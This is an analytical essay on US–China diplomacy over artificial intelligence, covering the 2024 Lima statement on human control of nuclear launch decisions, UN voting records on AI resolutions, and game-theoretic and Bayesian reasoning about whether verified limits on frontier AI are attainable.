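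The Lawfare article, written soon after Woodside, also offers two possible reasons why China held back, though its author had no inside knowledge of Chinese deliberations. The first is that the United States had already promised on its own to keep humans in control of its nuclear decisions, so it would have given up nothing new by making the same promise jointly, and the offer may have looked worthless. The second is "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Either could be true even if China was not planning an automated launch system.

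The Americans kept asking for a commitment, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited both China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide on nuclear use, Asia Financial reported. Sullivan announced the US–China statement to reporters in Lima on 16 November. According to the White House transcript, he made only modest claims for it. He called the principle "straightforward" and a good place to start, and said he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

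A reporter asked whether and how China had changed its position since September. Sullivan said he could not speak to Beijing's decision-making. Another asked whether the Chinese had shifted their position during the negotiation. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today."

Sullivan gave some details of the negotiations in the article that criticised Geneva's results. He wrote that the sentence on human control took more than a year to negotiate and was harder to agree on than it looked. One reason he gave was that China is inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. The other was that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral statement would open "daylight" between Moscow and Beijing.

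Independent evidence supports the reported length of the negotiation. Woodside and Lima were a year and a day apart, and the press was reporting American interest in the subject before Woodside. The channel used for the negotiation is less certain. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council, says on the ChinaTalk podcast that Sullivan discussed AI with Wang Yi, which fits the plan announced after Woodside. If the Washington Times is right that China refused in Geneva, Sullivan and Wang probably did more to produce the Lima sentence than the official dialogue did, though no participant has confirmed this.

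Sullivan's two reasons explain why China hesitated, but not why it agreed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang had privately accepted that AI required some cooperation, though with much less urgency than the Americans felt. Gewirtz says Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" on AI safety, then saw that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership and that joining in had little downside. He cannot say whether the Americans persuaded the Chinese or wore them down. He is also describing how AI got onto the presidents' agenda, a smaller step than agreeing to a sentence about nuclear weapons.

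### What agreeing could have cost Beijing

The most obvious risk for China was damage to its relations with Russia. If Russia had been resisting this language in international meetings, a Chinese endorsement would have left Moscow more isolated and made its objections harder to defend. Russia may also have had its own reason to dislike the principle. The Washington Times mentions Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system reportedly still in service that could launch missiles if the country's leaders were dead or incapacitated. Endorsing human control alongside Washington would have been at least a little awkward for Beijing while the Americans were accusing it of supporting Russia's arms industry during the war in Ukraine.

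Agreement could also invite further requests. Sullivan said in Lima that the idea was to begin with basic principles and "build from there". China wanted no discussion of its nuclear forces, so it had reason to be wary of an agreement that the Americans openly described as a first step. China also gave the Americans something they had wanted for a year without getting any relief from the chip export controls, which Sullivan defended at the same briefing.

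I doubt that any of these drawbacks was major. The Lima sentence does not mention Russia, and China could decline every later request. The long negotiation is not much evidence of major drawbacks either, because presidents meet rarely and a statement that missed one summit might wait for the next. If Xi and Wang felt as little urgency as Sullivan says, the negotiation would take about a year even without serious resistance.

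Sullivan also has a reason to present the sentence as hard to negotiate, because that makes it a bigger achievement. In 2024 he was more modest than in 2026, although he had as much reason to boast. Dean's public appeal supports part of Sullivan's account, since it shows that Washington had sought the same commitment from Russia and did not have it. The claims that Russia's opposition concerned Beijing, and that China took a risk by ignoring it, rest mainly on Sullivan's word. They matter because a concession that is hard to make may be better evidence of willingness to cooperate than an easy one.

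### The nuclear talks that stalled

China refused much more than it accepted in this period. On 6 November 2023, nine days before Woodside, Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, in Washington. It was the first such meeting in nearly five years (Kuramitsu, 2023, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*). Stewart asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risk. China's account of the agenda gave more space to existing treaties, non-proliferation and cooperation among the five recognised nuclear powers. A senior US official said afterwards that they would not claim to have learned anything new about China's build-up.

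There was no second round. By May 2024 the State Department was saying that China had declined a follow-up meeting and had given no substantive response to American suggestions, Asia Financial reported, citing the news site Semafor. The suggestions included better crisis communications and advance notice of missile tests. China had made its own proposal in February, urging the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty in which they would promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first.

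On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China had suspended the talks. He blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The sales were a real grievance, but they cannot be the whole explanation if China had already turned down a second meeting in the spring.

The size of the arsenals is another likely explanation. Kuramitsu gives roughly 3,800 warheads for the United States and 4,500 for Russia, while the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A country that is catching up has little to gain from describing its forces to a rival with several times as many weapons, and talks about openness might lead to talks about limits. The Lima sentence raised neither problem, since China could agree to it without revealing any numbers, locations or plans.

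At the June 2024 conference, Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China was reluctant to hold any discussion suggesting it might limit its nuclear build-up, but might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues, including AI, according to the Washington Times. He said this three weeks before China suspended the arms talks and almost five months before Lima, so he was not explaining a result he already knew. His remark suggests that the sentence was less a breakthrough in nuclear diplomacy than the one part of it that did not limit China's arsenal.

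## How the two countries voted and signed at the United Nations and elsewhere

UN voting records are harder to slant than readouts and recollections, which come from people who care how a meeting looks. The UN lists what each delegation did, and if a delegation later says it meant to vote differently, the clerks add a note but don't change the total. The records also cover many AI issues besides nuclear weapons, so they help show whether the Lima sentence was typical of how the two countries behave or an exception.

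### What a vote reveals and a consensus hides

The General Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus, which means without a vote. If no one objects when the president asks, the resolution is adopted and no country's position is recorded. Consensus means only that no member disliked the text enough to demand a vote, although PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts* (2024) took it to mean that all 193 members supported a US-led resolution on AI. Governments can also join a consensus while rejecting parts of what was agreed. The United States' *Explanation of vote* from November 2025 welcomes the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution but dissociates the country from five paragraphs of the report behind it.

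Co-sponsoring a resolution shows slightly more commitment than just supporting it, because someone in the government's capital has presumably read the draft and found nothing unacceptable in it. But a country commits to very little by adding its name to a draft that already has a hundred sponsors.

Outsiders learn the most from a recorded vote, mainly about the countries that do not vote yes. Delegations can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, which shows the words they object to, and can explain their votes afterwards. Resolutions on weapons go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, and then to the full Assembly a few weeks later, so most have two slightly different vote totals. All the resolutions below are non-binding.

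### The two civilian resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the American draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually known as resolution 78/265, without a vote. The United States had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). According to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly promoted safe AI systems that also help poorer countries develop. It called on governments to stop using systems that cannot comply with international human rights law.

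China's draft followed on 1 July. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), resolution 78/311, addresses the gap between rich and poor countries. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States, Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. The sponsors wanted all nations to "enjoy equal opportunities" in AI and urged governments to create a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for developing it.

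Both resolutions cover only the non-military domain, so they do not apply to weapons, military targeting or nuclear command. Neither sets a standard that a developer could fail to meet or assigns anyone to check compliance.

Each government co-sponsored at least one phrase that the other could quote against it. China co-sponsored the clause on human rights, although Washington had long criticised Chinese use of AI for surveillance. The United States co-sponsored language on a non-discriminatory business environment while its export controls kept advanced chips from Chinese companies. China thanked Washington for supporting the July resolution but also criticised American plans to limit investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

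Co-sponsorship therefore risked some embarrassment, and neither government changed its conduct to avoid it. Staying away would also have looked bad, because few governments want to be seen holding out against help for poorer countries when 140 others have signed up. Still, the United States could have let the Chinese draft pass without sponsoring it, and China could have done the same with the American draft in March. Both did a little more than necessary, which is a small sign of goodwill between the two delegations.

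### Military AI up to the end of 2024

Governments' discussions of military AI used to focus mainly on autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, governments have paid increasing attention since 2023 to AI in armed forces more generally, at the UN and at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023, and about 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed its short call for responsible use. A later Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, groups this summit with the next one and excludes China from the endorsers at both, but China did not endorse only the second summit's document.

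The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. It published a revised version that November and began to collect endorsements. The new signatories included Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Libya, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), and Defense and Munitions reported a State Department count of 47 states. China did not join, probably more because the declaration was an American initiative than because of its content. CNAS describes the declaration as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation, and China had just endorsed a similarly loose text from a summit hosted by the Dutch.

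The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer "Blueprint for Action". About 60 governments endorsed it, again including the United States. China declined to join them, two months before Lima. The blueprint contained the broad American, British and French wording of 2022 on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which the Lima sentence leaves out. The order of events suggests that China accepted the principle but objected to how broadly it was worded, or to adopting it alongside those governments. However, the blueprint also covered many other military uses of AI, and China may have objected to one of those provisions instead.

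On 24 December 2024, five weeks after the US and Chinese presidents met in Lima, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, 79/239, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. The United States and China both voted in favour, while Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution was general. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

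### The United States turns against UN texts

The two countries next disagreed over a civilian statement that promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. China, France, India and others signed it at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, as OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and his vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against too much regulation.

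In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI and a yearly global dialogue on governing it, both limited to civilian uses. It acted by consensus, so neither country's vote was recorded. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favor and the United States and Paraguay against.

The sharpest change came on military AI. In November 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea brought a follow-up to the 2024 resolution before the First Committee, which approved it by 163 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's official list. (*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives 166 votes in favour, but the official list is the better authority.) China voted yes again, while the United States switched from yes to no, joining Russia, North Korea, Israel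 and Burundi. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December, by 167 votes to 5, UN Press reported.

The main practical result was a three-day informal meeting. American diplomats saw the meeting as the start of a global regime with "centralized control" over AI and over American troops. They told the committee that the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They added that the United States was already the "gold standard" in military AI and welcomed discussing the subject with other countries, but outside the UN.

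The committee's separate votes on 14 paragraphs show how far apart the two countries had moved. The United States cast the only vote against three of them, and China supported all three. The United States did vote for one operative paragraph, which no country opposed. But its lone votes against three paragraphs other than the one on a new UN meeting, including one in the preamble, suggest that its objections went beyond that meeting.

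AI was one of many subjects on which the new US administration had stopped going along with UN texts, so this should not be read mainly as a judgement on AI or on China. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) describes the same behaviour across the whole committee. The United States demanded votes on resolutions that had previously passed by consensus, including one on preventing an arms race in space, and then voted against them. It was the only country to oppose the annual resolution on the treaty banning nuclear tests.

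The meeting that Washington had opposed took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such meeting under UN auspices. UN staff were to write a factual summary of it for the First Committee's session that autumn, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Neither China nor the United States signed the 20 principles presented at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, ThePrint reported. Only 35 of the 85 countries present did. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", a condition that would have let any signatory withhold whatever information it chose.

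### The resolution that quoted Lima

The vote most at odds with the Lima statement came on 31 October 2025, less than a year after the presidents made the statement. It was on a resolution drafted by Mexico, the first the Assembly had considered on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23. In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the affirmation by China and the United States on 16 November 2024, quotes it, and urges other states to make similar declarations.

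The United States voted against the resolution and China abstained. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it in the committee. France, Britain, Russia, Israel and North Korea joined the United States in opposing it, and India and Pakistan abstained with China. Many American allies, including Germany, Japan and Canada, also abstained, but Australia voted in favour.

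The text asks for considerably more than Lima did:

- The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, where the presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would plausibly cover the program that filters warning data, which the Lima sentence permits.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm human control and put it into practice, and to tell other governments about them voluntarily.
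- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures to make sure that human control lasts.
- It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that opened in September 2026.

France explained its own vote and those of the United States and Britain. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments complain that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and restate their broad 2022 commitment to human control.

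The stated complaint has some merit. The resolution's paragraph on the benefits of AI covers only benefits for disarmament, such as better ways to verify that states have reduced their arsenals. Four days earlier, the United States had told the committee that AI would reduce unintentional harm by making commanders more aware of their surroundings (the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025)). The resolution does not reflect that argument. Japan made a milder version of the same complaint and abstained.

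The missing paragraph about benefits seems a weak reason to vote against a text that repeats a country's own policy. The more likely obstacles are the demand covering entire command systems, the call to publish doctrine and the prospect of the subject returning every year. The Americans complained separately about repeated votes on nuclear resolutions. They also told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but China and Russia's refusal to engage in serious arms control, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

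The American no vote is therefore poor evidence that Washington has abandoned the principle it affirmed in Lima. The joint explanation is some evidence that Washington still holds to it. The Assembly had credited the 2022 wording only to France and Britain, and the Trump administration could easily have let it lapse. Instead, the administration renewed the commitment alongside its allies, though the joint statement does not mention the understanding with China.

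China's abstention is harder to interpret, because abstaining does not reveal a reason. The committee voted separately on two parts of the draft, a preambular paragraph about the technical failings of AI and the decision to put the subject on the next agenda, and China abstained on both. The committee did not vote separately on the paragraph about Lima, so the record does not show whether China would have supported it. China may have objected to the call to publish doctrine, since it had refused to discuss its nuclear forces with the United States.

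China has twice declined to support wording broader than the Lima sentence, in Seoul two months before it and in New York a year after it. Either decision alone might have been about the forum or some other part of a long document. Together they make it more likely that the sentence was narrow because China wanted it narrow, and that the broader American wording would have been much harder to agree on.

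Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which still did not support it. Switzerland also voted yes, but said the text did not address what human control of nuclear weapons specifically requires. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step held back by rivalry and by the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

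### The record as a whole

| Date | Text | Subject | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | Military, general | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 states |
| February 2023, revised November | US political declaration | Military, general | Author | Did not endorse | 47 states at one count |
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 on safe AI | Civilian | Lead sponsor | Co-sponsor | No vote |
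| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 on capacity-building | Civilian | Co-sponsor | Lead sponsor | No vote |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Military, including nuclear | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 states |
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 on military AI | Military, general | For | For | 159–2–5 |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Civilian | Did not sign | Signed | About 60 states |
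| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Civilian | No recorded position | No recorded position | No vote |
| October 2025 | Resolution 80/23 on nuclear command | Nuclear | Against | Abstained | 115–8–44 in committee |
| November 2025 | Resolution 80/58 on military AI | Military, general | Against | For | 163–5–5 in committee |
| February 2026 | Principles, A Coruña | Military, more specific | Did not sign | Did not sign | 35 of 85 states |
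| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel's members | Civilian | Against | For | 117–2–2 |

China has tended to support general and civilian texts more than military or specific ones. It has supported every civilian text on which it took a recorded position, and the most general of the military ones. It has not supported the more detailed military texts, any text on nuclear weapons broader than the Lima statement, or the declaration that the United States wrote.

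The United States' record depends on the date. Under Biden, it supported all six texts dated before 2025, whether civilian, military or partly nuclear. Under Trump, it has not signed or voted for any of the six since, and it has opposed the appointment of a civilian panel of scientists as firmly as it opposed a resolution on nuclear command. The two countries voted the same way on military AI in 2024 but differently in 2025 because the United States changed its vote on a very similar text and China did not.

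The votes since 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what the United States might agree to in direct talks with China. Trump has kept rejecting global rules for AI, most recently in Shenzhen, but his diplomats deliberately left room for talks outside the UN. China said after Geneva that it wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, yet it accepted the principle of human control of nuclear weapons in a private negotiation with the United States and then abstained when the General Assembly quoted it. On nuclear weapons, where they have reached some agreement, both governments have found it easier to deal with each other than to vote for the same words at the UN.

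## What an easy agreement can show about a harder one

By the end of 2024 the two governments had agreed on one narrow rule about nuclear weapons, and China had declined a broader version of it. This is evidence about verified limits on advanced AI only to the extent that the two problems are similar. We can use game theory to compare them. In the simplest games, two governments each decide whether to hold back without knowing what the other will do, and each combination of choices has a pair of numbers showing how well each government does.

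### Three games

The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each pair is the payoff to the government making the choice, and the second is its rival's. In the middle column, the government making the choice is the one that holds back.

| Game | Both hold back | One holds back alone | Neither holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping launch decisions human | (4,4) | (2,1) | (0,0) |
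| Limiting frontier AI, as a prisoner's dilemma | (3,3) | (0,4) | (1,1) |
| Limiting frontier AI, as a game of assurance | (4,4) | (0,3) | (2,2) |

In the launch game, holding back means keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. If Washington expects Beijing to do this, it gets 4 by doing the same and 1 by delegating the decision to a machine. If it expects Beijing to delegate, it gets 2 by keeping people in charge and 0 by delegating too. Washington does better with people in charge either way, because a machine that might start a war by mistake endangers its owner as much as anyone else. A government therefore gives up nothing by pledging to keep humans in control, and would make the pledge willingly even if it meant to cheat on every other agreement. A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might score the outcomes differently, which is presumably why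 the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

Limits on frontier AI (the most capable models) look very different if they are a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government whose rival holds back gets 3 points by also holding back and 4 by racing ahead. If its rival races, it gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each government does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 when each could have had 3. Promises don't help, because each government still does best by promising to hold back and then racing. Inspections and penalties might help. If inspectors always caught a government that raced alone, a 2-point penalty would reduce its payoff from 4 to 2, and it would do better to hold back and get 3. If they caught it only half the time, racing alone would average 3, the same as holding back.

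In a game of assurance, each government would rather hold back as long as the other does. Racing alone brings 3, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint, perhaps because the winner would be left with a dangerous system that it had built in a hurry. But holding back alone is still the worst outcome, so everything depends on what each expects of the other. Call the probability that the rival holds back *p*. Then:

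- holding back is worth 4*p* on average;
- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*;
- holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3.

A government will race if it thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of holding back, even though both would prefer to stop. It will hold back if it puts that chance at 80 per cent.

The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a game of this type. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race only 1. If racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, as their description of the game implies, the threshold falls to 1/9. They conclude that when a race is dangerous enough, verification "could be far from perfect" and still support an agreement.

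### Which game the governments are in

People who expect a race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they use the term. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen for versions of the argument that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a similar objection to a proposed ban on superintelligence, warning that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage. Holding back alone is the worst outcome in both versions of the AI game, so that objection does not settle which one applies. The two sides disagree about what a government would do if it were confident that its rival had stopped.

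McGuire led US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he calls the nuclear statement sensible but no template for harder agreements. He considers it "likely a class of one" because he can think of no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He thinks China is driven mainly by fear of falling further behind, and that it would probably break any limits it accepted unless it feared American reprisals. He wants Washington to change China's incentives by tightening export controls until the American lead is so wide that Beijing would welcome even modest limits on both sides.

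Katzke and Futerman take the opposite view. They argue that a race could provoke a war, produce a system nobody can control, or give a few people overwhelming power, so neither state should want to race if it trusts the other to stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Two states choose between racing and pausing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends mostly on how bad each state thinks losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. When they think the relative harm would be low, racing is the only stable outcome, and this range includes the prisoner's dilemma. When they think it would be higher, two outcomes are stable, one in which both race and one in which both pause, as in an assurance game. When they think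 it would be higher still, both pause.

Their model also has an outcome that the symmetrical games above leave out, in which the leader pauses because it is comfortably ahead and the laggard races to overtake it. This is a problem for McGuire's plan, because widening the gap doesn't necessarily make the weaker side stop. The model does support him in that the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level.

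The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a bigger concern for the claim that fear of losing control is growing than for the structure of the model. The preprint accepts that the room for a pause currently looks limited.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result with a different model. In it, two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety, the higher the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because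 a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is about firms that maximise profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much the winner of a race would gain. The two governments may answer these questions differently, and each acts on its own answer. If Washington saw an assurance game and Beijing saw a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing would race, and Washington would race too once it realised this.

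Different kinds of cooperation may also correspond to different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a "stag hunt", or assurance game. This is a classification rather than a finding, but it seems sensible. A government that learns a better way to test its own models usually benefits from using it, so two states that would cheat on limits may still be able to exchange testing practices.

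### Why a good record may say little

Even if both governments keep the Lima promise for twenty years, that would not show that they can be relied on to keep agreements about AI. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars they called the "managerial" school, who had found that states generally keep their treaties although hardly anyone enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to make. They compare the managerialists to a school board member who goes to concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that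 the orchestras with less practice are playing easier music.

Judging compliance with a treaty means allowing for its difficulty, or depth. Downs and colleagues measure depth by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement requires little or no departure, so states keep it without enforcement.

Deeper agreements can be harder to enforce. In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. If either cheats on a deal to cut tariffs, the other can respond by abandoning the deal for a time. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need threats of longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. At the model's discount rate, even a threat to retaliate forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.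 The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern would hold wherever cheating becomes more tempting as an agreement gets deeper.

By this measure the Lima statement has almost no depth, so one would expect perfect compliance whether or not the two governments could ever keep to limits on AI.

Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists suppose, and that some deep arms cuts around the end of the Cold War had no provisions for enforcement. If AI limits are a game of assurance, a deep agreement would depend more on each side's confidence that the other will comply than on the threat of punishment. Even then, a government that keeps an easy promise it had no reason to break gives its rival little evidence that it would keep a harder one.

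### What it takes for a promise to persuade

Rivals have trouble believing each other because a government that intends to cheat will try to sound just as sincere as one that doesn't. A promise is more convincing if making or breaking it brings a loss that a cheat wouldn't accept. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send such a costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by taking the loss up front, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that their own citizens would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

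*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more mechanisms. Installment costs are future payments that fall due whatever the other side does, such as the upkeep of a base abroad. Reducible costs are paid now, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word, as a tenant recovers a deposit. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

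Apart from any trouble it caused China with Russia, the Lima statement carried very little cost of any of these kinds. Neither side dismantled or built anything, committed to future spending, or handed over anything it could get back by complying. The best case for calling the statement a costly signal is that the presidents tied their hands by speaking in public. But a broken promise hurts a leader only if people find out and care, and they might not find out for years that a government had secretly automated its launch decisions.

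Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. Their paper is about how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival, but two of the difficulties they identify apply to almost any promise about AI. The first is that the balance of power can shift. A state might keep its word while the two sides are roughly equal, then break it once AI has given it an overwhelming advantage, because it would gain much more from cheating. The second is that a new government can take a different position, as the United States did in its UN votes after Biden left office.

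### Whether small steps build trust

People who favour small first steps often value them for changing the relationship, even if the steps reveal little about either side's intentions. Sullivan hoped to build on the Lima statement in this way.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed with a formal model that rivals can build trust through costly signals, but only if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Otherwise both kinds of state make the same gestures, and rivals can't tell them apart. Some realists think rivals must always assume the worst, while other scholars think well-meaning governments can find gestures risky enough to be believed but safe enough to attempt. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Their participants were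 not defending a country, so the results are better evidence for Kydd's logic than for how it works between Washington and Beijing. The Lima statement was safe enough for both governments to make, but it would have been about as safe for a government that would never accept limits on AI, so it is weak evidence that either one would accept them.

Small steps might also build habits and institutions, even if neither side has proved its good intentions. The managerial school holds that states usually break agreements because the text is unclear, they lack the capacity to comply, or circumstances have changed. Officials who already know each other can sort out many such problems before either side concludes that the other is cheating. Even McGuire, who expects little from China, grants that a dialogue on AI safety could establish relationships and prepare for real negotiations later.

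The Lima statement did little to build such habits. It created no office, timetable or reporting requirement, and the official dialogue met only once in 2024. Its main legacy was the experience its negotiators gained, and the leading American negotiator was soon out of government.

The value of extra trust depends on the game. In the assurance game above, a government would stop racing if its confidence in its rival rose from 60 to 70 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by one point however much the two governments trust each other, so small steps would help only if they led to inspections or penalties.

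### A rough calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much an event should change someone's mind. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer in 2023 thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the United States and China could reach verified limits on AI. Suppose also that a statement like Lima's had a 90 per cent chance of occurring if such limits were attainable and a 60 per cent chance if they were not. Across 1,000 imagined worlds:

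- limits are attainable in 200, and the statement occurs in 180 of those;
- limits are not attainable in 800, and the statement occurs in 480 of those.

The statement therefore occurs in 660 worlds. Limits are attainable in 180 of these, or about 27 per cent, so the observer should be slightly more hopeful about limits than before.

If the US and China inspected each other's AI facilities, that would be much stronger evidence that they could agree on limits than the Lima statement is, because governments that could not agree on limits would rarely allow such inspections. The table compares inspections with the statement under different assumptions about how much Beijing gave up by agreeing to it.

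| Event | Chance if limits are attainable | Chance if they are not | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, cheap for Beijing | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Lima statement, fairly costly | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Lima statement, very costly | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Mutual inspection | 50% | 5% | 71% |

A drawback for Beijing makes the statement stronger evidence only if it would have put off an uncooperative Chinese government more than a cooperative one. If annoying Russia had halved both chances, to 45 and 30 per cent, the estimate would still be 27 per cent. This is Kydd's condition in another form. The drawbacks were probably modest, so the two upper rows seem more realistic than the third. On those rows, the estimate would rise from one in five to between a quarter and a third.

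We learn more from an easy test when the two sides fail it. With the figures for an easy agreement, a final failure to agree on the statement would have cut the estimate from 20 per cent to about 6. But it can take time to know whether a failure is final. Anyone who concluded after Woodside that the two sides would never agree on the statement would have been proved wrong a year later.

The result also depends on the starting figure. Someone who began at 5 per cent would reach only about 7 per cent after an easy statement like the one in Lima, and 34 per cent after a mutual inspection. It would also be a mistake to repeat the update for Geneva and for each co-sponsored resolution, because they were not independent. They all came from the same effort by the two governments to steady relations, so the later ones added less evidence.

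### What to look for after 2024

If the statement was merely shallow, both governments would probably keep repeating the principle whether relations are good or bad, because they give up nothing by doing so. They might also add similar principles. But they would probably resist any agreement that opened their forces or laboratories to each other, or slowed their best developers. This explanation is consistent with a lapse in the talks, and also with a new dialogue that produces only general statements.

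If the statement was a concession that signaled Chinese willingness to compromise, Beijing should go on to accept other things it has disliked, such as the broader wording on informing and executing nuclear decisions or a resumption of the suspended talks on nuclear risk. China would have less excuse than the United States for failing to follow through, because Xi is still in power, whereas Biden, who made the promise for the United States, has left office.

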